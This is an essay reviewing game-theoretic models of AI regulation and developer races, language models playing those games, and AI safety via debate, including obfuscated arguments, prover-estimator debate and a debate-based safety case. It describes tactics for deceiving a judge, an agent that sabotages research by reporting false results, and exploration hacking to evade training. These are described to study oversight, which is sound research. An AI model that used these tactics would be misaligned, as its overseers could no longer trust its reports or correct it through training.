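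The payoffs are harder to validate. Balabanova and colleagues write that there is not yet clear and abundant data on the effects of regulatory mechanisms, and argue that waiting for it would take too long. Alalawi and colleagues ask for studies that test their predictions in the real world.

### The regulation game played by language models

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) wrote the payoffs into a prompt and had language models choose for the user, the developer and the regulator. Each game used three copies of one model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, and the copies could not communicate. The researchers varied the cost of enforcement, the reward for catching violators and the harmfulness of unsafe products, and ran games of one round and of ten. The one-round results differed from the theory and between the two models.

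| Do users know the regulator's record? | Cost of enforcing | Theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.5 | Mostly violations and lax regulation | Users mostly stay away, regulators often enforce | Close to GPT-4o |
| No | 5 | Violations and lax regulation | Users mostly stay away, regulators often enforce | Trust, compliance and enforcement |
| Yes | 0.5 | Trust, compliance and enforcement | Close to the theory | No trust, violations and lax regulation |
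| Yes | 5 | Little trust or enforcement | More trust and compliance than in the theory | No trust, violations and lax regulation |

The third row matters most because it covers the case behind the original paper's main conclusion. Telling users about the regulator's record made regulation work when GPT-4o played but made it fail when Mistral Large did. Over ten rounds without this information, GPT-4o's compliance and enforcement started high and declined, while Mistral Large's dipped and then recovered. The researchers also gave one player at a time a personality, for example by making the regulator strict or the user risk-averse, but only in the case with conditional trust, cheap enforcement and harmful unsafe products. The two models then behaved more alike, and the usual outcome was no trust, violations and lax regulation, the opposite of what the theory predicts for that case.

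If these results are used to test how human regulators behave, GPT-4o and Mistral Large are stand-ins, meaning language models that take the place of the people or institutions the theory is about. Past attempts to validate simulated societies of language models give no general assurance that the models choose as regulators do. The two models reached opposite outcomes in the third row, so at least one of them is a poor stand-in there, but the experiment doesn't show which.

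The theory and the experiment also describe different things. Alalawi and colleagues predict which choices will spread as people copy successful peers over a long period. In a one-round game, a language model reads a list of payoffs and answers once, with nobody to copy. The theory's predictions and the language model's answers could therefore differ even if the theory were right about regulators and the language model imitated a regulator perfectly.

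Buscemi and colleagues do not treat the disagreements as evidence against the theory. They suggest, for example, that GPT-4o's distrustful users may reflect training data in which the public only partly trusts AI. More generally, they think that either the models' training biases them or the models capture nuances that game theory leaves out. They call these explanations hypotheses. But if agreement supports the theory and disagreement reveals something about training data, no result could have counted against the theory.

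The experiment is much better evidence about the language models themselves. One of its stated purposes is to learn how AI agents might respond if organisations used them to help draft rules for AI, and for that question GPT-4o and Mistral Large are the subjects of study rather than stand-ins. An organisation using one of them this way would have good reason to worry that the advice might depend on which model it had bought. Both models are now several generations old, so the disagreement between them is of more interest than their particular answers.

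### A race between two developers

Regulators influence developers, but so does the fear that a less careful competitor will beat them. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model two developers racing for supremacy in some area of AI. They say they used a model because data on the race are hard to obtain.

In each round, a developer chooses Safe or Unsafe. Safe costs c and moves the developer forward at speed 1, while Unsafe costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed, s. The winner takes a prize B, and developers who tie share it. A developer who always chooses Unsafe loses everything with probability p_r, and one who chooses Unsafe half the time runs half that risk. The model contains three strategies: always choosing Safe, always choosing Unsafe, and choosing Safe first and then copying the rival's last move.

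When the prize is far larger than the earnings from single rounds, the model's main results take only a few lines. Suppose a safe developer needs W rounds to finish. Two safe developers each expect B/2W per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times sooner, so each expects (1 − p_r)·sB/2W. Mutual safety is better for both if

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, and expects (1 − p_r)·sB/W while the safe one gets almost nothing. If a rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safety has the higher average payoff only when

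p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

This is also the condition under which imitation favours safety in the model. With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without being forced to. Between the two thresholds, they would all be better off safe but drift towards Unsafe, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation. Below 33%, Han and colleagues advise against it, because speed makes developers better off on average.

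The advice depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. A government would leave the developers alone if it believed the risk was 30%, but step in if it believed the risk was 40%. The calculation also leaves out effects on anyone other than the developers in the race. Han and colleagues show that their results for fast races hold if the racers share the damage from a disaster, but harm to bystanders would strengthen the case for regulation even when the risk is below 33%.

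### The race played by people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play a version of this game for money, telling each to act for a company in a technological race. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, giving an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

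Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

One would expect the maximum risk to matter because it changes the expected earnings. Over nine rounds, a player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe collects 9 × 2.4 + 100 = 121.6 points, and keeps them with a probability of 90%, 40% or 10%, depending on the maximum risk. The table gives the expected earnings for each combination.

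| Player's choice in every round | Rival's choice in every round | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Against a Safe rival, always choosing Unsafe nearly doubles a player's expected earnings at 10%, but reduces them at 60% and reduces them far more at 90%. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earns more than Safe at every level, though only slightly more at 90%. The expected earnings from always choosing Unsafe fall by three-quarters between 60% and 90%.

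The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on public record before collecting data so that they could not later adjust them to the results. They predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. They also predicted that a player's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, would influence Unsafe choices more strongly at 90% than at 60%.

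Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analyses cover 338. The data did not support the hypotheses. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. With groups this large, a big difference is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Participants' choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play either. These results count against Fernández Domingos and Han's original model, and they acknowledge that people behaved differently from its predictions.

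The researchers then revised the model, mainly because many participants had opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival. The revised model predicted clearer differences at lower risk, so they added the 10% treatment. Participants in that treatment chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in either of the other groups in simple comparisons. The researchers deserve some credit for predicting this before they had the data, but any theory in which people dislike losing money would have predicted it too.

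The comparison also has a weakness, because the researchers ran the three treatments on different dates between June 2024 and July 2025 and did not randomly assign participants to risk levels. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and choice of gamble, the differences between treatments from the second round on are no longer significant.

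### What went with Unsafe choices

The data did not support the preregistered hypotheses, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. They chose these analyses after seeing the data, which makes the findings exploratory, and a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

The strongest pattern was that players tended to follow their rivals. After a round in which a player had chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers call the rival's last move the most robust predictor. But in the type of regression they preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline tendency to choose Unsafe, the odds are about 1.3 times as high, and the effect just misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs in how often they choose Unsafe.

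The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is more fragile and applies only to some situations in the game. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, with a p-value of 0.048. If the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice, the p-value rises to 0.113. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing it again were slightly higher for those who were ahead.

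Position is hard to interpret in any case, because choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead, so a player's lead partly reflects that player's earlier choices. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their regressions do not isolate the effect of one round on the next. A new experiment could separate the effect of position from that of earlier choices by giving randomly chosen players a head start of one step and seeing whether their rivals take more risks.

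### A model built from the results

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model of their experiment, using four strategies. Two always make the same choice. The other two copy the rival's last move, one after opening with Safe and the other after opening with Unsafe. They chose these strategies based on the regressions, including ones that copy because players appeared to copy their rivals, and both openings because the first choice was important.

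The model also has two settings for noise: β, which controls how strongly payoffs influence copying, and the rate at which players switch strategies at random. At the researchers' reference setting, β = 2, the model predicts extreme shares of Unsafe choices: 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% at the three levels of risk (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Real participants chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time.

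The collapse to 1.9% comes from an odd rule that a loser cannot suffer a setback. A player who opens with Safe and then copies an opponent who always chooses Unsafe earns 0.6 in the first round and 2 in each of the other eight. This player finishes half a step behind and keeps all 16.6 points. At 90% risk, the winner can expect only a tenth of 118.4, or about 12, so the narrow loser does better and its strategy takes over the simulated population. How often participants chose Unsafe does not suggest that they noticed this. The rule also fits AI development poorly, because a company in second place can have an accident too.

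Fernández Domingos and Han adjusted the model's noise to fit the data better. Their best fit has a random-switching rate of 0.05 and β = 0.01. When β = 2, a player who meets a peer earning 50 points more is practically certain to copy that peer, but when β = 0.01 the chance is only 62%. As β approaches zero, the four strategies become equally common and the predicted share of Unsafe choices approaches 50% at every level of risk. All three observed shares are within 14 percentage points of 50%, so adding noise was bound to improve the fit.

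The fitted model broadly reproduces the participants' behaviour, with more Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10% and little difference between 60% and 90%. The researchers chose the strategies and the noise with this pattern in view, so the match is calibration rather than a held-out test. It does show that a few simple rules can produce behaviour like the participants'. To test the model, the researchers could fix all its settings now, predict the share of Unsafe choices at another maximum risk, such as 30%, and then run that treatment.

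### Advice about competition

Fernández Domingos and Han recommend that policy focus on reducing competitive pressure and encouraging cooperation, not only on individual risk. Their experiment varied individual risk, but every participant had one rival and the same 100-point prize, so there was no comparison group with less competition. The researchers list this among the study's limitations.

The results do not rule out explanations that have little to do with racing. In any single round, Unsafe earned more points than Safe whatever the rival did, and two Unsafe players earned twice as much as two Safe ones. Some participants may have chosen Unsafe just for the extra points. An experiment aimed at the policy question would keep the round payoffs and the risk of a setback, but give some pairs a guaranteed 50 points each instead of a prize for the leader. If those pairs chose Unsafe as often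 as the pairs competing for the prize, the competition would not explain the choice.

Even a clear effect would only show how people behave when they play for a few pounds, for about twenty minutes, against one anonymous stranger. An AI company has many rivals, and its decisions pass through boards, lawyers and safety staff. The experiment is still far better evidence of how people respond to incentives like these than a simulation is, and it showed that the original model was wrong about this.

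### Testing comprehension before interpreting play

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same race. They started from the problem that a language model can return a valid answer, such as "Unsafe", without having kept track of the score or worked out what the choice is worth, and that answer then changes every later round. The regulation experiment has the same problem, since Buscemi and colleagues interpreted the choices of GPT-4o and Mistral Large without reporting any test of whether the models could follow the game.

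Pham and colleagues propose an audit with four levels. The first, verification, is to check that the program running the game applies the rules correctly. The second is to check that the language model can recall the rules, follow the state of the race and calculate payoffs. The third is to check that its choices stay the same when the wording or the labels change but the game does not. The fourth, done only after the other three, is to compare its play with that of people.

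Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024, produced 685 answers to six kinds of questions on the comprehension test.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Scoring the end of a race | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state of a race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a round | 22.2% |
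| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen answered questions about the rules well enough to seem to understand the game, but it got the expected payoffs wrong five times out of six. The argument about risk in this race depends on those payoffs, so Qwen's choices could not show whether they lead players to behave as the theory predicts.

Its play also depended on labels. Pham and colleagues told the game as several stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Choices in six of the stories differed from those in a plain version of the game when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe. The researchers did not fully separate the choice of letters from other features of the runs, so they treat this as a warning sign and not as a measured effect.

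They then compared 420 sequences of play from seven newer models with the records of 340 human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%.

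That close match meant little. In a statistical model that predicted players' next choices, the rival's previous move carried 48% of the weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. No other feature of the game predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well either. When the researchers sorted all the sequences into eleven common patterns, people appeared in every one, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the rival's last move about as much weight as people did, but chose Unsafe less than half as often. A researcher choosing a model to stand in for people could have picked a different one depending on which of these measures they put first.

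The models' choices depended far more on their instructions than people's choices did on temperament. Among human players, the gamble they had chosen had almost no correlation (−0.015) with how often they picked Unsafe. For the models that Pham and colleagues tested in this way, replacing the most cautious description of the company's executive with the most daring one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A researcher who writes such descriptions to make simulated executives more realistic may largely be determining the result.

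Pham and colleagues also checked their human data by repeating the original regression, and got nearly identical coefficients, such as 0.606 instead of 0.607 for the rival's previous move. This verifies the earlier calculation but does not replicate the finding, because it uses the same people's choices.

Pham and colleagues report the comprehension test only for Qwen, which is not among the seven models they compared with people, and this is an important gap in the audit. The newer models may well be much better at arithmetic and keeping score, but the paper does not show this. The human participants did have to pass a comprehension test before playing, and 27 of the 471 recruits were excluded after failing it five times.

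## Debate between AI systems: a theorem and its human tests

The games in the last section describe how regulators and developers might behave. In work on debate, researchers instead design a game and try to choose rules that make honesty the winning strategy. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI system, decides who won. The judge may be unable to answer the question alone. The researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that systems trained to win debates learn to tell the truth.

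*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method with the example of someone choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of objections until one of them has no reply, instead of listing everything that matters about the two places, and the judge only has to assess where that line ends.

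### The theorem

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a result from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory computers need to solve problems. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer after a debate of polynomial length if both debaters play perfectly.

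The proof is short because it builds on a standard result. Any PSPACE problem can be restated as asking whether there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, until a quick final check comes out true. Alice argues for "yes" and chooses the first move and each further move, while Bob chooses the replies. If both play optimally, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes. The judge only has to run the final check.

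Longer debates cover more problems. With one debater, the judge can settle questions in NP, whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. Each extra exchange extends this to a class that is probably larger. If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, which contains all the others.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. There are 6 primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are 7. The judge asks her for the count in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 7, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice has to split that range too.

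| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 alone | 1 | 0 |

Alice ends up defending the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. The judge has added four pairs of numbers and tested one number. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, the debate takes n splits, while testing every number would take 2ⁿ tests.

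### Perfect debaters and a perfect judge

Bob wins this debate because he knows the true count in every range. Nobody knows the count for very large ranges, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite still takes about 2^(n/2) steps. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. If Bob knew that the total was wrong but had to guess at each split which half contained the lie, he would have only a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of following it to the end, which is 1 in 16 here and about one in a million after 20 splits.

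The judge must be reliable too. Suppose the judge tests numbers correctly except for 91, which the judge takes for a prime although it is 7 × 13. There are 31 primes below 128. Alice claims 32, and at each split she adds the extra prime to the half that contains 91. Her other counts are true, so Bob loses if he disputes one of them. If he disputes the false count at each split, he arrives at 91 and the judge rules for Alice. The judge is right about 127 of the 128 numbers but still gets the debate wrong. Perfect play makes this problem worse, because a perfect liar will always find the judge's one mistake.

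In their theorem, Irving and colleagues can choose a judge to suit each problem, which nobody can do with people. They worry that human judges will favour conclusions that fit the judges' existing beliefs, and they call the complexity results "analogies only". Irving later wrote about ways to strengthen debate against systematic human error, which he identified as a weak point.

Debate's value for oversight depends on whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which Irving and colleagues say is an empirical question. Their own experiment used a program as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This result could have gone the other way, so it is evidence about that judge. But the liar could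 not misstate a pixel's value, and most arguments leave more room for deception.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of the game in which human debaters argued about physics problems, such as one about icebergs, in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters soon found tricks that the theorem does not allow for. They dodged questions and made vague statements whose meaning they could settle later. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to deal with each trick. To counter vagueness, for example, they proposed saving a copy of the debater at each statement, so that the opponent could question a copy with no access to what came later in the debate.

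They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so there must be a flaw somewhere, but neither of them can locate it. Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The dishonest debater says that it has no factors, picks some number X, and makes two claims:

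1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but identifying which one requires knowing something about where the factors lie. A debater who could do this reliably for any X could factor the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again, and the debate almost always ends on a small range that contains no factor.

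The honest debater also has an argument, a proof that the quick test works. The dishonest debater can reply that this proof surely contains a mistake that is hard to locate. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it is flawed but can't find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because the honest side could probably convince the judge that a flaw in a proof about testing is much easier to find than a factor. They were more troubled by the physics debates, where they saw no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

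They also describe a recipe for the dishonest debater, who picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right and has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove nearly anything.

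Judges could not reject an argument just for being long, because the honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the structure filled in. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step, and even that may not be enough, since a judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only 37% sure that all of them hold.

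Theorists had pointed out the underlying problem years earlier, since it follows from limiting the debaters' computing power. The trials showed that people arguing in ordinary language can often construct such arguments, and that the tactic does not depend on special mathematics. "Often" here rests on worked examples and a small team's experience, not a measured rate. Even so, the trials tested an assumption and showed that it failed, which a simulation whose debaters had unlimited computing power could never have done.

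### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by giving the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and breaks it down in turn. This repeats until a human judge rules on the last claim. Alice gains points when Bob's estimates at one level conflict with those at the next, or with the judge's ruling, in the direction she predicted. She loses points when she predicts the wrong direction, and Bob's score is the negative of hers.

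Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his estimate is off by about one percentage point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

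This creates a difficulty for an honest Alice, because Bob can attack a good argument by slightly lowering every probability until the conclusion looks doubtful, although no single estimate is far wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument has sensitivity S if, when each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most S·ε. Suppose an argument has five subclaims, all true. If the conclusion needs all five, S is 5. If it needs only a majority, at least three must change before the conclusion does, so S is 5/3.

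The scoring works because the stakes rise by a factor of S in each round. Number the rounds down from d to 0, so that the stakes in round k are S^(−k), and let e_k be the error in Bob's estimate of the claim then under debate. An honest Alice always picks the subclaim on which Bob is furthest out. By stability, the answer that Bob's new estimates imply for the current claim is wrong by at most S·e_(k−1), so her expected gain in round k is at least

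S^(−k)·(e_k − S·e_(k−1)) = S^(−k)·e_k − S^(−(k−1))·e_(k−1).

The amount subtracted here equals the amount added in the next round, so every term cancels except the first, S^(−d)·e_d. Alice therefore has a net gain whenever Bob's opening estimate was wrong.

High sensitivity also makes training harder. The leftover term shrinks as S^d grows, and training needs roughly S^d debates to get a useful signal. Take an argument with six levels and five subclaims at each step, which has 15,625 claims at the bottom. If a majority of subclaims is enough at every step, S^d is about 21. If every subclaim has to be true, S^d is 15,625, and debate has no advantage over checking every claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that delicate arguments such as mathematical proofs may fall outside the protocol, and suggest that debaters could write those in a form that a computer can check.

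### What the new theorem still assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace debaters of unlimited computing power with two debaters, Alice and Bob, of comparable power. "Comparable" still allows a large gap, because the bound on Bob's effort grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Nobody could run the procedure it uses to construct the strategy, because each step uses the true answers.

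An honest Alice must know the answer to every subclaim she might have to defend, and must be able to find a stable argument. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects her claim even though it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as an error on the side of safety, which it would be if the claim were false. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The debaters must also have similar abilities, because a much stronger Alice could hide things from Bob. The theorem also treats the human judge's answers at the bottom of the debate as true, even when the judge is mistaken, for example in believing that 91 is prime.

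The main theorem in the first version was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it needed the overall probability of each subclaim. The last three authors found the error by checking the derivation and repaired it, according to the July 2026 version. This was a failure of verification, and experiments with human debaters would probably never have revealed it. Checking the derivation, however, cannot show whether real questions have stable arguments.

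Whether they usually do is an open question. Commenting on a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes said counterexamples are easy to give but may be relatively rare. She praised the mathematics but said the protocol does not solve the examples in her original report. Her problem had been to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, which a protocol that rejects both does not do. Irving agreed that the work should not much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. He added that later experiments had lacked the statistical power to detect it.

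There is also some evidence against the assumption that training will find the equilibrium. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents to play prover-estimator games and found that they settled into degenerate strategies that either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no information. Other designs may do better, but training evidently does not reach the theorem's equilibrium by default.

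### Debates judged by people

More recent experiments test the simpler question of whether reading a debate makes people more accurate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, both before and after an exchange with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 448 sessions, two copies of the model argued opposite sides. In another 448, one copy argued for an assigned answer that was right about half the time, an arrangement known as consultancy.

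Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for people with mainstream views, at 15 percentage points compared with 5 for sceptics. But debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its advantage differed because consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, while it seemed to help the sceptics.

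*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each saw one debate, in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028), but stayed at about 50% with consultancy.

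This improvement is uncertain. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, 38 of them correctly at first and 53 afterwards. Guessing between two answers gives 50% on average, and a final score of 57.6% from 92 people is compatible with guessing. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group. If some people were unsure and guessed again, their accuracy would have risen towards 50% without any help. The final difference between debate and consultancy was 9 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −6 to +24. Together with the larger experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the result makes it fairly likely that debate helps people with questions like these, but not by a reliable amount.

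Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges might make up for individual bias. When Carro and colleagues combined participants' verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further.

None of this tests the theorem's more ambitious claim, because the debates were short, the claims debated were simple, and nobody had trained the debaters to win. An obfuscated argument spreads its flaw over many steps, and three turns of 100 words are too short for that.

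### Debates judged by models

Researchers can run far more debates if a weaker language model does the judging. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did this with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, for which a program can check the answers. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed. Neither copy had to defend an assigned answer, which makes the comparison fairer, because forcing a consultant (a model that argues without a critic) to defend a wrong answer can make debate look better by comparison.

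They tried five pairs of models and scored the judges by macro-F1, an average of how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, not significant |
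| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant |

A simpler prompt halved the first gain, to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. Among gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts, the share that included an independent check fell from 82% with consultancy to 31% with debate. Elasky and colleagues rightly treat their explanation as a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairs, and they make no claim about questions that a program cannot check.

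The experiment's most awkward result for the theory is that rebuttals made no difference, and the critic's first statement produced the whole improvement. In the theorem, debate gets its power from extra exchanges, each of which lets the judge settle harder problems. The experiment supports the more modest idea that a second opinion from a good critic is useful.

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to model judges without giving them any prior belief, and the results varied across models.

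| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The one for Claude Sonnet 4 was not (p = 0.068).

### Can a model judge stand in for a person?

Whether results from a model judge count as evidence depends on who will judge in practice. Elasky and colleagues want to know whether a model can label answers for training another model, and their experiment tests that directly. If people will judge instead, the model is only a stand-in, and someone has to show that it responds to debates as people do.

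The table from Carro and colleagues doesn't allow a fair comparison of people with models because they started at different accuracies. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so most of them started near 85% and had little room to improve, while people started below 50%. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also told some models to hold a false general belief. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 13% before the debate and 8% after it. A stubborn person might also have stayed wrong, but the model may just have been following its instructions, a problem Carro and colleagues acknowledge.

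Similar average accuracy doesn't show that an AI judge makes the same mistakes as people. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates and human judges after 70.1%. But when GPT-4o judged the sessions that people had judged, it gave the same verdict only 67.9% of the time. If both accuracy figures cover the same sessions, GPT-4o was wrong in only about 47% of the cases that the person got wrong. That share would have been 30% if their errors were independent and 100% if they were identical.

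That matters because debaters can exploit a judge's mistakes, such as the earlier judge's error about 91. A debater trained to win in front of GPT-4o will learn to exploit GPT-4o's mistakes, but this won't test the mistakes that only people make. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained against a weaker model did learn to exploit it, although accuracy on mathematical problems also improved. People disagree with one another too, so the 67.9% should be compared with how often two people give the same verdict on the same debate.

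Model judges may still be useful for a first comparison of protocols. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, debate beat consultancy with human judges and with every kind of model judge. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with debate than with consultancy, while human judges seemed to. One agreement and one apparent disagreement are too few to rely on. More experiments in which people and models judge the same transcripts would show how often the protocol that works better for models also works better for people.

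### What a proof can carry

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company would have to establish before it relied on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it works. The case rests on four claims, and mathematics can support some of them much more than others.

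| Claim | What a proof can contribute | What someone has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium | A definition of the equilibrium and the score to expect there | Whether the models left good strategies untried |
| Near equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases | The bound, if arguments are stable, Alice knows her subject and judges are reliable | How often those conditions hold for real questions |
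| The error rate stays low while the agent is in use | Limits on the damage before retraining corrects a new error | How quickly the work changes, and whether retraining keeps up |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | Very little | How secure the agent's computers are, and what its errors would do |

For the first claim, the main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her score hardly falls, she was probably not relying on Bob to hold back.

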